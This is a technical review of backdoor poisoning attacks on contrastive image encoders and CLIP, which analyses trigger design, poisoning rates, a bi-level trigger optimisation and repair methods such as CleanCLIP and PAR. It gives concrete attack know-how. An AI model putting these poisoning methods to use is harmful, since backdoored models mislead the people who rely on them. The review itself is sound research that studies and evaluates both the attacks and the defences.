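An attacker who only supplies data cannot choose how the victim will crop, flip or recolour it, so the trigger has to survive those changes. Saha and colleagues' square often does not, because many crops cut through it or leave it out. CTRL, which Li, Pang and colleagues introduced in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, replaces the square with a faint pattern that covers the whole image, so every crop contains part of it.

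Drawing on CTRL, Li and colleagues also speculate that augmentation invariance may be the general reason encoders are easy to backdoor. They support this with a derivation, a theorem and measurements, and the measurements are the strongest evidence.

### A trigger that every crop contains

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples. CTRL strengthens a few of these patterns, only in the two channels that carry colour, because people notice small changes in colour less than in brightness. The resulting ripple repeats across the picture, so cropping removes only part of it, and it still looks like a ripple when flipped. The attacker adds it to photographs of the target concept, as Saha and colleagues did with their square.

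Cropping usually removes part or all of a small trigger in a corner, a problem that CTRL avoids. In a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, a crop of 23 by 23 pixels, about half the area, can sit in 100 positions. Only one of them includes the whole of a 5-by-5 square in the corner, so the chance that two random crops of this size both include it is 1 in 10,000. All 100 positions include a square in the middle of the image.

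Li and colleagues compared the attacks at a poisoning rate of 1% with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. They used the datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and a version of ImageNet-100 shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives the range of success rates across the three training methods.

| Poison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9–12.2% | 0.5–1.1% | 1.4–1.6% |
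| CTRL's ripple | 61.9–85.3% | 42.3–83.9% | 20.4–39.2% |
| Square in a random place | 33.2–53.1% | 4.2–6.3% | 5.5–10.2% |
| Square in a fixed corner | 10.5–11.2% | 1.2% | 1.1–1.3% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 10.7–11.1% | 1.2–1.3% | 1.0–1.4% |

The two rows for the square give the most informative comparison because they differ in little except the square's position. In the corner, where crops rarely include it, the attack does no better than chance. The gap between CTRL and the randomly placed square is harder to interpret because the ripple and the square differ in size, visibility and texture as well as in how well they survive cropping. PoisonedEncoder's low score is weak evidence of how well that attack works, because Li and colleagues tested it on a task it was not built for. It combines pictures of the target with particular images that the attacker wants misread, which makes it a form of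 targeted poisoning.

CTRL's success rate varies widely with the network and with which target photographs carry the ripple. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it was 85.3% on ResNet-18 but 38.3% on ShuffleNet-V2, another small network. Selecting the photographs at random gave 85.3%, selecting those closest to the centre of the class gave 57.1%, and spreading the selection over the class's sub-groups gave 31.2%.

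Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, reran CTRL and got only 23.9% to 34.8% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to better training, since their encoders classified about 90% of clean images correctly and the original ones about 80%. Better training can't be the whole explanation, because CTRL did somewhat better on ImageNet-100 than in the original paper, reaching 35.6% to 46.6%, even though their encoders were again far more accurate than the original ones (71% to 77% against 40% to 46%). Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) later compared six attacks in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* and rated CTRL as highly sensitive to both the dataset and the training method.

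### Three terms in one similarity

To explain why the ripple ends up near the target, Li and colleagues use a simplified model. Let x be a clean picture of the target, r the trigger on its own, and x\* the picture with the trigger added. The model assumes that the encoder mixes the two linearly:

$$f(x_*)=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,f(r)$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the embedding. A superscript + marks the second view. If the second view mixes in the same way, multiplying out the similarity of the two triggered views gives

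$$f(x_*)^{\top}f(x_*^{+})=(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+})+\alpha^2 f(r)^{\top}f(r^{+})+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^{\top}f(r^{+})+f(r)^{\top}f(x^{+})\big]$$

Training raises the left-hand side because the two views are a positive pair. The first term on the right compares the two clean views, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the bracket compares the target picture with the trigger.

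At α = 0.3, the clean views have a weight of 0.49, the trigger has 0.09, and the two cross terms together have 0.42. Suppose the encoder matches both the clean views and the trigger perfectly, but places the target and the trigger at right angles. The total is then 0.58. The first two terms are at their maximum, so the total can rise only if the target and the trigger move closer together. If their similarity reaches 0.5, the total is 0.79, and if they coincide it is 1. According to Li and colleagues, this is how a loss that rewards only invariance pulls the trigger towards the target.

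The weight of the cross terms, 2α(1−α), is greatest at α = 0.5. At α = 0.05 or 0.95 it is only 0.095, so training does little to connect the trigger with the picture if the trigger barely affects the embedding or drowns out the picture. The derivation also requires the encoder to represent the trigger the same way in both views, which is why Li and colleagues chose a pattern that crops and flips leave intact.

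### What unit length does to the argument

Contrastive methods compare directions, so they treat every embedding as having length 1. Linear mixing is hard to reconcile with this. If f(x) and f(r) both have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, the squared length of their mixture is

$$\lVert(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)\rVert^{2}=1-2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-\cos\theta)$$

For any α strictly between 0 and 1, this equals 1 only when cos θ is 1, meaning the trigger and the target already coincide. A weighted average of two different points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. So if the mixing rule held exactly for embeddings of length 1, the trigger and the target would have to coincide even before training.

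Rescaling the mixture to length 1 fixes its length but weakens the argument in a different way. In the example with α = 0.3 and the target and trigger at right angles, each triggered view has a length of √0.58, or about 0.76. Dividing the similarity of 0.58 by both lengths gives 1, so the two triggered views already match perfectly, and the loss on that pair no longer pushes the encoder to bring the trigger and the target together. The algebra shows where the cross terms could link the two, but does not show that training must form that link.

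A second difficulty is that the derivation treats α as fixed, while a real encoder learns how much attention to pay to the trigger. Saha and colleagues' control experiment makes the difference visible. With the trigger in one view only, the model gives a similarity of

$$f(x_*)^{\top}f(x^{+})=(1-\alpha)f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+})+\alpha f(r)^{\top}f(x^{+})$$

At α = 0.3, the term that ties the trigger to the target still has a weight of 0.3, so the model predicts a substantial backdoor. But the measured success rate was 1.1%, so in the model's terms, the encoder seems to have made α small.

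Li and colleagues claim only that linear mixing holds approximately for some encoders. Chen, Gui and colleagues use a similar sum with an extra term for what the sum misses. The loss of spread they measured in triggered images suggests that the weights shift during a successful attack, because with a fixed α, a panda with a trigger would keep a weight of 1−α on the panda however long training went on. When Dai and colleagues reran the attacks, they similarly found that triggered images form a dense group whatever their original class, though not necessarily near the target.

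### A lower bound on entanglement

At test time the attacker puts the trigger on pictures of other things, and the theorem in Li and colleagues' paper concerns those. It states that if x̃\* is a non-target picture with the trigger and x is a clean picture of the target, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde{x}_*)^{\top}f(x)\big]\;\geq\;\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

Here ε measures how far training falls short of perfect alignment, so two views of an image have a similarity of at least 1−ε. The proof assumes linear mixing and a trigger that augmentation leaves unchanged.

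The first step applies the alignment condition to a poisoned training image, so the three-term sum must be at least 1−ε. The first two terms contribute at most (1−α)² and α². The third, the cross term, must supply the rest, so the similarity between target and trigger is at least 1 − ε/(2α(1−α)). The second step concerns the non-target picture, whose own content has weight 1−α but contributes nothing on average, because uniformity spreads unrelated images out until most are nearly at right angles. The trigger has weight α, and multiplying α by the similarity from the first step gives the bound.

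With ε = 0.1, the bound takes these values:

| α | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 |

The peak is at α = 1 − √(ε/2), which is about 0.78 here. Li and colleagues read the rise and fall as a prediction about entanglement itself, in which a weak trigger has little influence and an overly strong one dominates the embedding and spoils the effect. A lower bound can't establish the claim about strong triggers. When the bound falls from 0.55 to −0.05, it no longer guarantees that triggered images resemble the target, but they may still do so. The proof also has the length problem, because its first step treats the mixed embedding as if it had length 1.

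The predicted fall is plausible for a simpler reason. If the trigger accounts for nearly all of a poisoned image's embedding, the encoder can match the image's two views by the trigger alone, and the loss doesn't depend on where the encoder embeds the target images.

### The measured entanglement ratio

The evidence for a rise and fall comes from a measurement that does not depend on linear mixing. Li and colleagues took 800 clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and made ten augmented copies of each, which gave 80,000 reference points. They added the trigger to 1,000 other images and found the 100 reference points nearest to each in the embedding space. The entanglement ratio is the average share of those neighbours that belong to the target class.

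As the trigger's strength increased, the ratio rose from 0 to 100% and then fell gradually back to 0. At the peak, all the nearest neighbours were pictures of the target. With the strongest trigger none were, so the triggered images had moved away from the target altogether. The starting value of 0 is puzzling, because about a tenth of the test images should show the target anyway, so an encoder that ignored the trigger would be expected to score about 10%.

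The attack success rate followed the same course but fell later. Li and colleagues attribute the delay to the classifier, which assigns every point in the embedding space to a class, so triggered images can drift some distance from the target images before they cross a boundary. They also ran a supervised attack for comparison, and its success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there as the trigger grew stronger. A supervised network can learn to associate the trigger with the "truck" label directly, so triggered images don't need to lie near images of trucks.

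This supports Li and colleagues' account much better than the theorem does. A trigger can be too strong for contrastive learning, which is hard to explain if only detection matters, because a stronger trigger should be easier to detect. But the strength of the ripple is only a proxy for α, which nobody measured, and the experiment used a single small dataset.

Triggered images also seem to keep some relation to the target when the classifier has no class for it. Li and colleagues trained an encoder on one dataset and a classifier on another that lacked the target class, "truck". Triggered images tended to be classified as classes such as "bus", "pickup truck" and "train". This resembles how Saha and colleagues' square pulled images towards whole families of dogs or cats.

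### Where the 99% figure comes from

The summary of the CTRL paper gives a success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10, but the highest figure in its main comparison is 85.3%. The attacker can use different trigger strengths for the poison and at test time, and the main comparison used 50 for the poison and 100 at test time. With SimCLR, keeping the poison at 50 and increasing the test strength from 50 to 250 raised the success rate from 36% to 99%. (Another experiment in the paper gives 67.3%, not 36%, for a strength of 50, and Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.) The 99% figure therefore applies to an attacker who can make the trigger five times as strong at test time as it was in training.

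A stronger trigger at test time does not undo the backdoor, even though a stronger trigger in training can prevent it. The linear model offers a possible reason. Training fixes where the encoder places the trigger. Suppose it has placed the trigger exactly on the target, and that a panda lies at right angles to both. After stretching to length 1, the similarity between a triggered panda and the target is

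$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^{2}+(1-\alpha)^{2}}}$$

This is 0.39 at α = 0.3, 0.71 at α = 0.5 and 0.99 at α = 0.9. It always rises with α because the test image plays no part in forming the link, and the trigger overpowers the panda. A moderate trigger works best in training, because the encoder then has to encode both the trigger and the image. At test time, the best trigger is the strongest one the attacker can use without being detected.

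The low training strength makes the attack vulnerable to noise. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the training images as a defence, CTRL kept a high success rate up to a noise level of 16 on the 255-step brightness scale. At a level of 25, the success rate fell to 16%, while clean accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. They attribute the drop in success to the faintness of the ripple.

### Triggers that look like an augmentation

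Surviving augmentation is not enough to make a faint change a good trigger. A slight shift in colour over the whole picture survives cropping and flipping as well as the ripple does, but *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Hanrong Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such triggers tend to fail in practice.

Their attacker is stronger than the one considered here, because it retrains a finished encoder to install the backdoor. The results still help explain the mechanism, because the retraining deliberately pulls triggered images towards the target. If a trigger fails even then, the cause is probably how the encoder processes it. They tested several triggers that work well in supervised learning, including WaNet, which warps the picture very slightly, and two Instagram colour filters. Averaged over six combinations of pretraining and test dataset, WaNet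 succeeded 10.9% of the time and the two filters 25.9% and 21.5%. An attack of the same kind with a visible patch reached 96.9%.

Hanrong Zhang and colleagues explain the failures with a short proof. Call an encoder perfectly trained if it gives every augmented version of an image exactly the same embedding, so that for any augmentations A₁ and A₂ in the set S that the training uses,

$$f(A_1(x))=f(A_2(x))$$

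If the trigger T is one of the augmentations in S, it can take the place of A₂. A panda with the trigger then has the same embedding as any other view of that panda, so the encoder cannot map it to the target. In the linear model, this is the case α = 0.

No real encoder is perfectly trained, and few triggers exactly copy an augmentation. But Hanrong Zhang and colleagues argue that an encoder's invariance extends somewhat beyond the augmentations it was trained on, far enough to cover most faint alterations. To check this, they started from a SimCLR encoder and trained a network to tell WaNet images from ordinarily augmented ones. The network separated them poorly, and a plot of its features showed heavy overlap between the two groups.

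The proof assumes that the encoder stays invariant, so it fits a data-poisoning attacker better than the paper's own attacker, who retrains the encoder and can break that invariance. An attacker who only supplies images cannot do this, because the victim's training still rewards invariance on every clean image, and clean images far outnumber poisoned ones.

Their own attack, INACTIVE, searches for a trigger that is hard to see but lies as far as possible from the augmentations in hue, saturation and brightness. Its success rate averaged 99.1% over the same six combinations. Removing the part of the objective that pushes the trigger away from the augmentations lowered the rate from 99.6% to 67.8% on CIFAR-10, from 98.0% to 52.3% on a set of traffic signs and from 99.8% to 62.6% on a set of house numbers. This is better evidence that distance from the augmentations matters than the failed triggers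 are, because the trigger had to stay faint in both versions. Distance is not sufficient, however. When the trigger was no longer chosen so that triggered images lie near the target, the rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.2%.

The failures are also less consistent than the theory suggests. One colour filter reached 73.0% on the traffic signs with one encoder and 2.5% with the other. CTRL's ripple, installed by the same retraining, averaged 29.3% but reached 98.0% in one combination. Resemblance to an augmentation seems to make a backdoor harder to install, but not impossible.

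This qualifies Li and colleagues' thesis. Invariance helps the attacker only if the encoder has not learned to ignore the trigger; otherwise it hinders the attack. The encoder probably doesn't learn to ignore the ripple because no augmentation changes colours in the same way. Colour jitter shifts the whole image in one direction, whereas the ripple's colour changes alternate over short distances.

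### One more augmentation

Whether a trigger survives depends on which augmentations are used. Li and colleagues trained with random crops, flips, colour jitter and greyscale conversion, but left out the blurring in SimCLR's original recipe. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it tends to erase fine ripples.

Sun and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100 with SimSiam. Adding a blur to the victim's augmentations reduced CTRL's success rate from 35.6% to 1.0%, which is chance level for 100 classes. Clean accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 71.0%, too little to suggest that the encoder had stopped learning. The blur may have removed the ripple from the training views, taught the encoder to ignore fine texture, or done both. Either way, training the encoder to be invariant to one more transformation eliminated the backdoor, which suggests that invariance in general is not the weakness.

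*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), which attacks networks that sort unlabelled images into groups, still selects triggers that are stable under cropping, resizing, flipping and colour changes. Its triggers are local marks in random positions, so a trigger does not have to cover the whole image.

### Training a trigger against a simulated victim

A fixed pattern can fail as soon as the victim changes the recipe. Sun and colleagues therefore let an optimisation find the trigger. Their method, bi-level trigger optimisation or BLTO, trains a small network g that takes any picture and returns a slightly altered copy, with no colour value changed by more than 8 steps out of 255. The attacker trains g on a simulated victim:

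$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(t_1(g(x))),\,f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_b}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

The right-hand part simulates the victim by training an encoder f, with weights θ, on the dataset D_b, which contains the current poison, using ordinary contrastive learning. The left-hand part then adjusts g so that f maps altered images of any class close to images x_r of the target after random augmentations t₁ and t₂. The attacker alternates between the two parts and occasionally restarts the simulated encoder from scratch. The attacker never accesses the real victim's training process.

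At 1% poisoning, BLTO's attack success rate was 84.6% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% to 99.8% on ImageNet-100. Without simulating the victim's training, g was optimized against an encoder that never trained on the poison, and success on CIFAR-10 fell to 72.0% with SimCLR, 60.1% with BYOL and 17.4% with SimSiam. A trigger whose features match the target's in one encoder can evidently stop matching after the victim trains on it.

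BLTO's success rate on ImageNet-100 was 98.6% without blurring and 99.1% with it. The trigger was optimised against a simulated victim that also used blurring, so this result does not show whether BLTO would survive an augmentation the attacker had not anticipated. BLTO did carry over to other architectures. A trigger that Sun and colleagues optimised on a ResNet-34 succeeded 82.7% of the time against a vision transformer. Dai and colleagues rated BLTO as having low sensitivity to both dataset and training method.

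For the target "nautilus", a sea creature with many tentacles, Sun and colleagues show an optimised trigger with tentacle-like patterns spread over the image. They argue that such a trigger is hard to crop or blur away. It also resembles the target from the start, so the encoder has less to learn. Chen, Gui and colleagues discounted BLTO's score in their own comparison for this reason. BLTO's success rate reflects both the link the encoder learned from the poison and the resemblance that was already there, so it is weaker evidence about how contrastive training creates a backdoor than it appears.

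### The pressure to spread out

Sun and colleagues add an explanation for the weakness of earlier attacks that is unrelated to cropping. Alignment ties the trigger to the target within each poisoned image, but uniformity pushes poisoned images away from each other, as it does any distinct images. Because they all carry the same trigger, this encourages the encoder to give less weight to what they share.

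The size of this push depends on the temperature in the loss. In a SimCLR batch of 512 images with 1% poison, a poisoned view has about 10 other triggered views among its 1,022 negatives. If the encoder gives those 10 a similarity of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, the triggered views account for about 5% of the total push at a temperature of 0.5, which Li and colleagues used. At 0.2, the value in Sun and colleagues' initial SimCLR experiment, they account for about 35%. This may partly explain why CTRL did worse in the rerun with SimCLR, but it cannot explain why CTRL also did worse with BYOL and SimSiam, which have no explicit negatives and no such temperature.

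To test the idea, Sun and colleagues tracked alignment and uniformity loss on triggered images during training on CIFAR-10. BLTO's images had a lower alignment loss than those of CTRL and the square, meaning that the two views of each image matched better. They also had a clearly higher uniformity loss, meaning that they stayed more tightly bunched. The same pattern appeared with BYOL and SimSiam. Sun and colleagues conclude that a successful attack has to resist uniformity. They suggest that BLTO does this because its trigger changes with the image, so the poisoned images do not all share the same mark.

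The measurements are consistent with that account but do not establish it. Triggered images that have gathered around the target are by definition close together, so a high uniformity loss may be either a cause or a result of a successful attack. A better test would hold the poison fixed and vary only how strongly training encourages uniformity.

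## How captions tie a trigger to a concept

In image-only training, the poisoned pictures alone have to connect the trigger to the target concept. With captioned images, the attacker can put the trigger on any photograph and write a caption about the target, so a training example can pair the two without the photograph showing the target.

Carlini and Terzis backdoored a CLIP model by poisoning 0.01% of its training pairs this way, whereas most of the image-only attacks described so far altered 0.5% or 1% of the images.

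### The caption as a label

Suppose a poisoned pair matches a photograph of a boat, with a checkerboard patch in the corner, to a caption about basketball. CLIP's loss trains the encoders to pick this caption out of the captions in the batch. The boat doesn't help, because boats in the clean data come with captions about boats. The patch is the only part of the picture that regularly comes with captions about basketball, so the encoders learn to associate the two. Supervised networks learn a trigger from wrongly labelled images for the same reason.

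By a rough estimate, using the patch can cut the loss on a boat image with a basketball caption about tenfold. Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024 pairs, so guessing evenly among the captions gives a loss of ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9, and an encoder that relies on the boat will do worse. If one clean caption in a thousand is about basketball, a batch contains about one besides the poisoned caption. An encoder that treats the patch as a sign of basketball then has about two captions to choose from, and a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.7. The boat doesn't help the encoder find the basketball caption, whereas in image-only training the encoder can use the dog instead of the patch to match two views of a poisoned Rottweiler.

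This would explain why, in the caption experiment by Chen, Gui and colleagues, triggered images of unrelated things planted the backdoor more reliably than triggered images of the target.

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, found a similar difference on a larger scale. They trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, with 1,500 poisoned pairs and "banana" as the target. When they put the trigger on random images and replaced the captions with ones about bananas, the attack success rate was 99.9%. When they put it only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas, the rate was 83.6%. So the trigger can become linked to the target by appearing in the same picture, as in image-only training, but a false caption links them more reliably.

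None of this requires augmentation invariance. CLIP's loss compares one crop of an image with one caption, never two views of the image, and it would reward the encoder for using the patch even if the crop always covered the whole picture. The link also doesn't depend on the cross terms in Li and colleagues' model, which pull the trigger towards the picture it is printed on. Here that picture shows a boat, and the pull towards basketball comes from the caption.

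### Moving the image or moving the text

CLIP trains its text encoder as well as its image encoder, which works against the attacker. In supervised learning the label is fixed, so the network can fit a poisoned example only by changing how it processes the image. In CLIP, as Carlini and Terzis point out, training can raise the similarity between a poisoned image and its caption by moving the image's embedding, the caption's embedding, or both.

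Only a change in the image encoder helps the attacker, because at test time the user compares new triggered images with class descriptions that the attacker did not write. If training has only moved the embedding of one odd caption towards that of one boat picture, a picture of a goose with the patch will be no closer to "basketball" than before.

Carlini and Terzis therefore use many different captions. They search the training data for captions that contain the name of the target, such as "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team". Most of the results describe the target, though some fit badly, including one about a basketball hoop on a rural house. Changing the image embedding is then a simpler way to fit the poisoned pairs than changing how the text encoder treats every one of these captions.

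They make this argument for targeted poisoning, where a single image appears with many captions. In a backdoor attack the images vary too, and a short calculation suggests that this also helps. Let $v_i$ be the embeddings of n triggered images before the encoder has learned to use the patch, and $t_i$ the embeddings of their captions, with averages $\bar v$ and $\bar t$. If the image encoder adds a small shift δ to every triggered image, or the text encoder adds a small shift ε to every caption, the total similarity rises by

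$$n\,\delta^{\top}\bar t\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\,\varepsilon^{\top}\bar v$$

For shifts of equal size, the most that moving the image or text embeddings can gain is proportional to the length of the other side's average. The squared length of an average of many unit vectors is roughly their mean pairwise similarity. For ordinary images in Carlini and Terzis's model, this is about 0.1, so $\bar v$ has a length of about 0.32. If captions about basketball have a mean similarity of 0.6, then $\bar t$ has a length of about 0.77, and moving the images gains more than twice as much as moving the text. The 0.6 is an assumption, and the calculation ignores the rescaling of embeddings to length 1, but it suggests that the captions should be similar in meaning and the pictures should vary.

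Clean pairs probably also help keep the caption embeddings from moving. If the text encoder moved basketball captions away from photographs of basketball, the loss on all the clean basketball pairs would rise.

Carlini and Terzis did not test their argument by comparing varied captions with a single repeated one. Their follow-up experiments vary the number of poisoned pairs, the position and size of the patch, and the size of the model and dataset. They mention that an attacker can also poison the text encoder on purpose.

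### Three hundred pairs in three million

In their main backdoor experiment, Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on Conceptual Captions. They placed a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard in the upper left corner of the poisoned training images and the test images. They trained 32 models per setting, using about 10,000 GPU-hours in total. With 300 poisoned pairs, zero-shot classifiers assigned triggered images to the target, one of 1,000 ImageNet classes, about 50% of the time. Accuracy on clean images did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

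Saha and colleagues, who attacked image-only training, poisoned about 650 of some 130,000 images. That is 50 times the rate Carlini and Terzis used, but only about twice as many examples. The 0.01% figure is therefore low partly because Conceptual Captions is large.

Bansal and colleagues needed even fewer poisoned examples. On the same dataset and with the same kind of image encoder, their attack succeeded 98.1% of the time with 300 poisoned pairs and 95.3% with 75. They trained for 64 passes through the data instead of 30, in batches of 128 pairs instead of 1,024. Their poisoned captions also followed the pattern "a photo of a banana", which is close to how a zero-shot classifier describes its classes. Carlini and Terzis took their captions from the training data, so training pulled the triggered images towards a wider range of sentences. The experiments differ in too many ways to show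 which of these changes made the attack stronger.

Carlini and Terzis also found that after they poisoned 0.01% of the data, the embeddings of two triggered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images. By the approximation used above, the average embedding of triggered images has a length of √0.78, or about 0.88. This is also their average cosine similarity to a single common direction, so the rest of the picture has little influence on the embedding once the patch is present.

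The printed formula for Carlini and Terzis's backdoor z-score divides by the variance, but this is probably a misprint, because they seem to have divided by the standard deviation. They describe 0.78 as five standard deviations above what one would expect. The difference in means is 0.68, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.136 and a variance of about 0.018. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37, but the scores they discuss run from around 0 to 5.9.

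### Position and size of the patch

Carlini and Terzis expected a patch that always sits in the same corner to be easier to learn than one that moves around. To check this, they trained 80 models, eight for each combination of five poisoning rates and two ways of placing the patch. With 75 poisoned pairs, the fixed patch gave a z-score of 2.5 and the moving patch a score near zero, as they expected.

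Above about 300 poisoned pairs, the randomly placed patch became more effective than the fixed one. Adding more pairs improved the random patch greatly but the fixed patch only slightly. An encoder trained on random placement also responded to the patch anywhere on the test image, whereas one trained on the corner patch responded less when the patch was elsewhere. Carlini and Terzis call this surprising and offer no explanation. A few examples may be enough to learn a pattern in one place but not one that can appear anywhere, and the more general detector, once learned, may be less affected by crops that shift or trim the corner.

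The patch can be very small. With 75 poisoned pairs and images of 224 by 224 pixels, a 2-by-2 patch failed, but a 4-by-4 patch, which covers 0.03% of the image, worked to some extent. The effect grew with patch size up to 16 by 16 pixels. Larger patches were not significantly better, and the effect may have started to fall at 32 by 32.

That possible decline resembles what happened with CTRL's ripple, which stopped working when Li and colleagues made it too strong during training. But the explanation for CTRL is hard to apply here. In CTRL the picture connects the trigger to the target, so a trigger that overwhelms the picture loses that connection, whereas here the caption provides it. With only eight models per size, the decline may also be due to chance.

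### Zero-shot classifiers and linear probes

Carlini and Terzis found that backdoors that worked on zero-shot classifiers did not always work on linear probes, but they did not explain the difference. In their targeted poisoning experiments, the two kinds of classifier were vulnerable in the same cases.

One possible explanation is that training pulls triggered images towards captions about basketball, but not directly towards photographs of basketball. A zero-shot classifier compares images with text, so it picks up the link. A linear probe learns its boundaries from photographs alone, so a triggered image could lie near the text for "basketball" without falling on the basketball side of those boundaries.

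Consistent with this, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) say in *Perturb and Recover* that their CLIP backdoors do not transfer easily to large vision-language models, which reuse only CLIP's image encoder, because the backdoor is not effective without the text encoder. They give no measurements to support this. Their explanation also does not easily account for targeted poisoning, where captions alone again move the image embeddings, but the attack fools the probe as well as the zero-shot classifier. A probe can probably be fooled if the triggered embeddings move far enough, but the cause of the gap remains unclear.

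### Repair with clean pairs

If the backdoor is a learned link between a patch and a group of captions, further training on data without the patch might weaken it. Bansal and colleagues tried this on their poisoned models with 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. Simply continuing CLIP's normal training on these pairs had almost no effect, so they added a second loss:

$$\text{total loss}=a\cdot(\text{CLIP loss})+b\cdot(\text{within-modality loss})$$

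The first term is the usual loss for matching images with captions. The second is an InfoNCE loss within each modality, which trains the image encoder to match each image with a strongly augmented copy and the text encoder to match each caption with a slightly reworded copy. The constants a and b weight the two terms.

The table gives the attack success rates. The overlay is faint noise across the whole picture, and the warp is the slight distortion from WaNet. The last column covers attacks in which the poisoned images kept their original captions about bananas.

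| Training | Patch | Overlay | Warp | Patch with true captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining only | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% |
| Then clean pairs, CLIP loss | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% |
| Then clean pairs, within-modality loss | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Then clean pairs, both losses (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% |
| Both losses during poisoned pretraining | 90.7% | 99.2% | 88.4% | 0.01% |

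The within-modality loss alone removed the backdoor most thoroughly, but it reduced zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from about 19% to between 11% and 13%, because nothing kept the images and captions aligned. With both losses, accuracy stayed between 18% and 19%.

The embeddings changed as well. Bansal and colleagues compared 500 clean images with triggered copies of the same images. In a model trained without poisoned data, the average cosine similarity between an image and its copy was about 0.80. In the poisoned model it was 0.19, so the trigger had almost replaced the picture's content in the embedding. CleanCLIP raised the similarity back to about 0.72.

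This works because no image in the repair set contains the patch, so the encoder has to match each image with its altered copy by their other content, and detecting the patch doesn't help. In image-only training on poisoned data, the same kind of matching creates backdoors because the patch is in the training images and helps the encoder match them. The last row of the table supports this explanation, since three of the four backdoors survived when Bansal and colleagues used the same two losses from the beginning on poisoned data.

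Clean data alone is not enough either, as the second row shows. This is likely because the poisoned model already handles clean pairs well, and its response to the patch does not affect the loss on images without one, so ordinary training does little to change that response. The within-modality loss trains the encoders on a new task, which changes them much more.

The lowest figure in the last row shows that, with both losses in pretraining, the patch failed when the images really showed bananas. It succeeded 90.7% of the time when the captions were false. An encoder can use the banana to match a banana photograph with its caption, but it needs the patch to match a boat with a caption about bananas. Under Saha and colleagues' account, however, the patch should have worked with genuine banana pictures, because the added loss rewards the encoder for finding something that an image and its altered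 copy share. The poisoning rate was a tenth of theirs and the classifier used text, so the two results are not directly comparable.

CleanCLIP's success varied with the trigger and with the number and source of clean pairs. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch succeeded 53.0% of the time and the overlay only 5.9%. When the clean pairs came from the captioned image set COCO, the patch succeeded 29.3% of the time and the overlay never did. With pairs from another set, SBU Captions, the patch succeeded 2.5% of the time and the overlay 19.7%.

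Bansal and colleagues also retrained the image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 labelled images, which reduced the success rate of all four attacks to 0.2% or less. They conclude that retraining removed the backdoor from the encoder, which fits the rise in similarity between clean and triggered copies from 0.19 to about 0.65. But the new classifier doesn't use the text encoder, so some of the reduction may be the same gap that Carlini and Terzis saw between zero-shot classifiers and probes.

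### What the repair disturbs

Bansal and colleagues believe that CleanCLIP works because it makes each encoder relearn its own modality independently, which breaks the false connection between the two. Singh and colleagues dispute this. They assume an attacker who controls only the data. To save computing time, they fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP models on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned. They replaced the usual noise in the triggers with more regular patterns, such as coloured stripes, low-contrast triangles and the word "Watermarked".

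The table shows the attack success rates for the ResNet-50 model before and after repair. PAR is Singh and colleagues' own method.

| Trigger | Poisoned model | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise overlay | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Striped overlay | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
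| Text watermark | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

CleanCLIP was much less effective against stripes than against noise. Singh and colleagues suspect that its augmentations produce changes similar to noise and so train the encoder to ignore noise triggers in particular. When they added stripes to the augmentations, the success rate of the striped overlay fell from 61.8% to 0.1%. The success rate of the text watermark, which does not resemble stripes, fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%.

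This agrees with the proof by Hanrong Zhang and colleagues that a perfectly trained encoder cannot respond to a trigger that matches one of its augmentations. It also shows that augmentation invariance can counteract a backdoor created through captions. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't know which augmentation to add.

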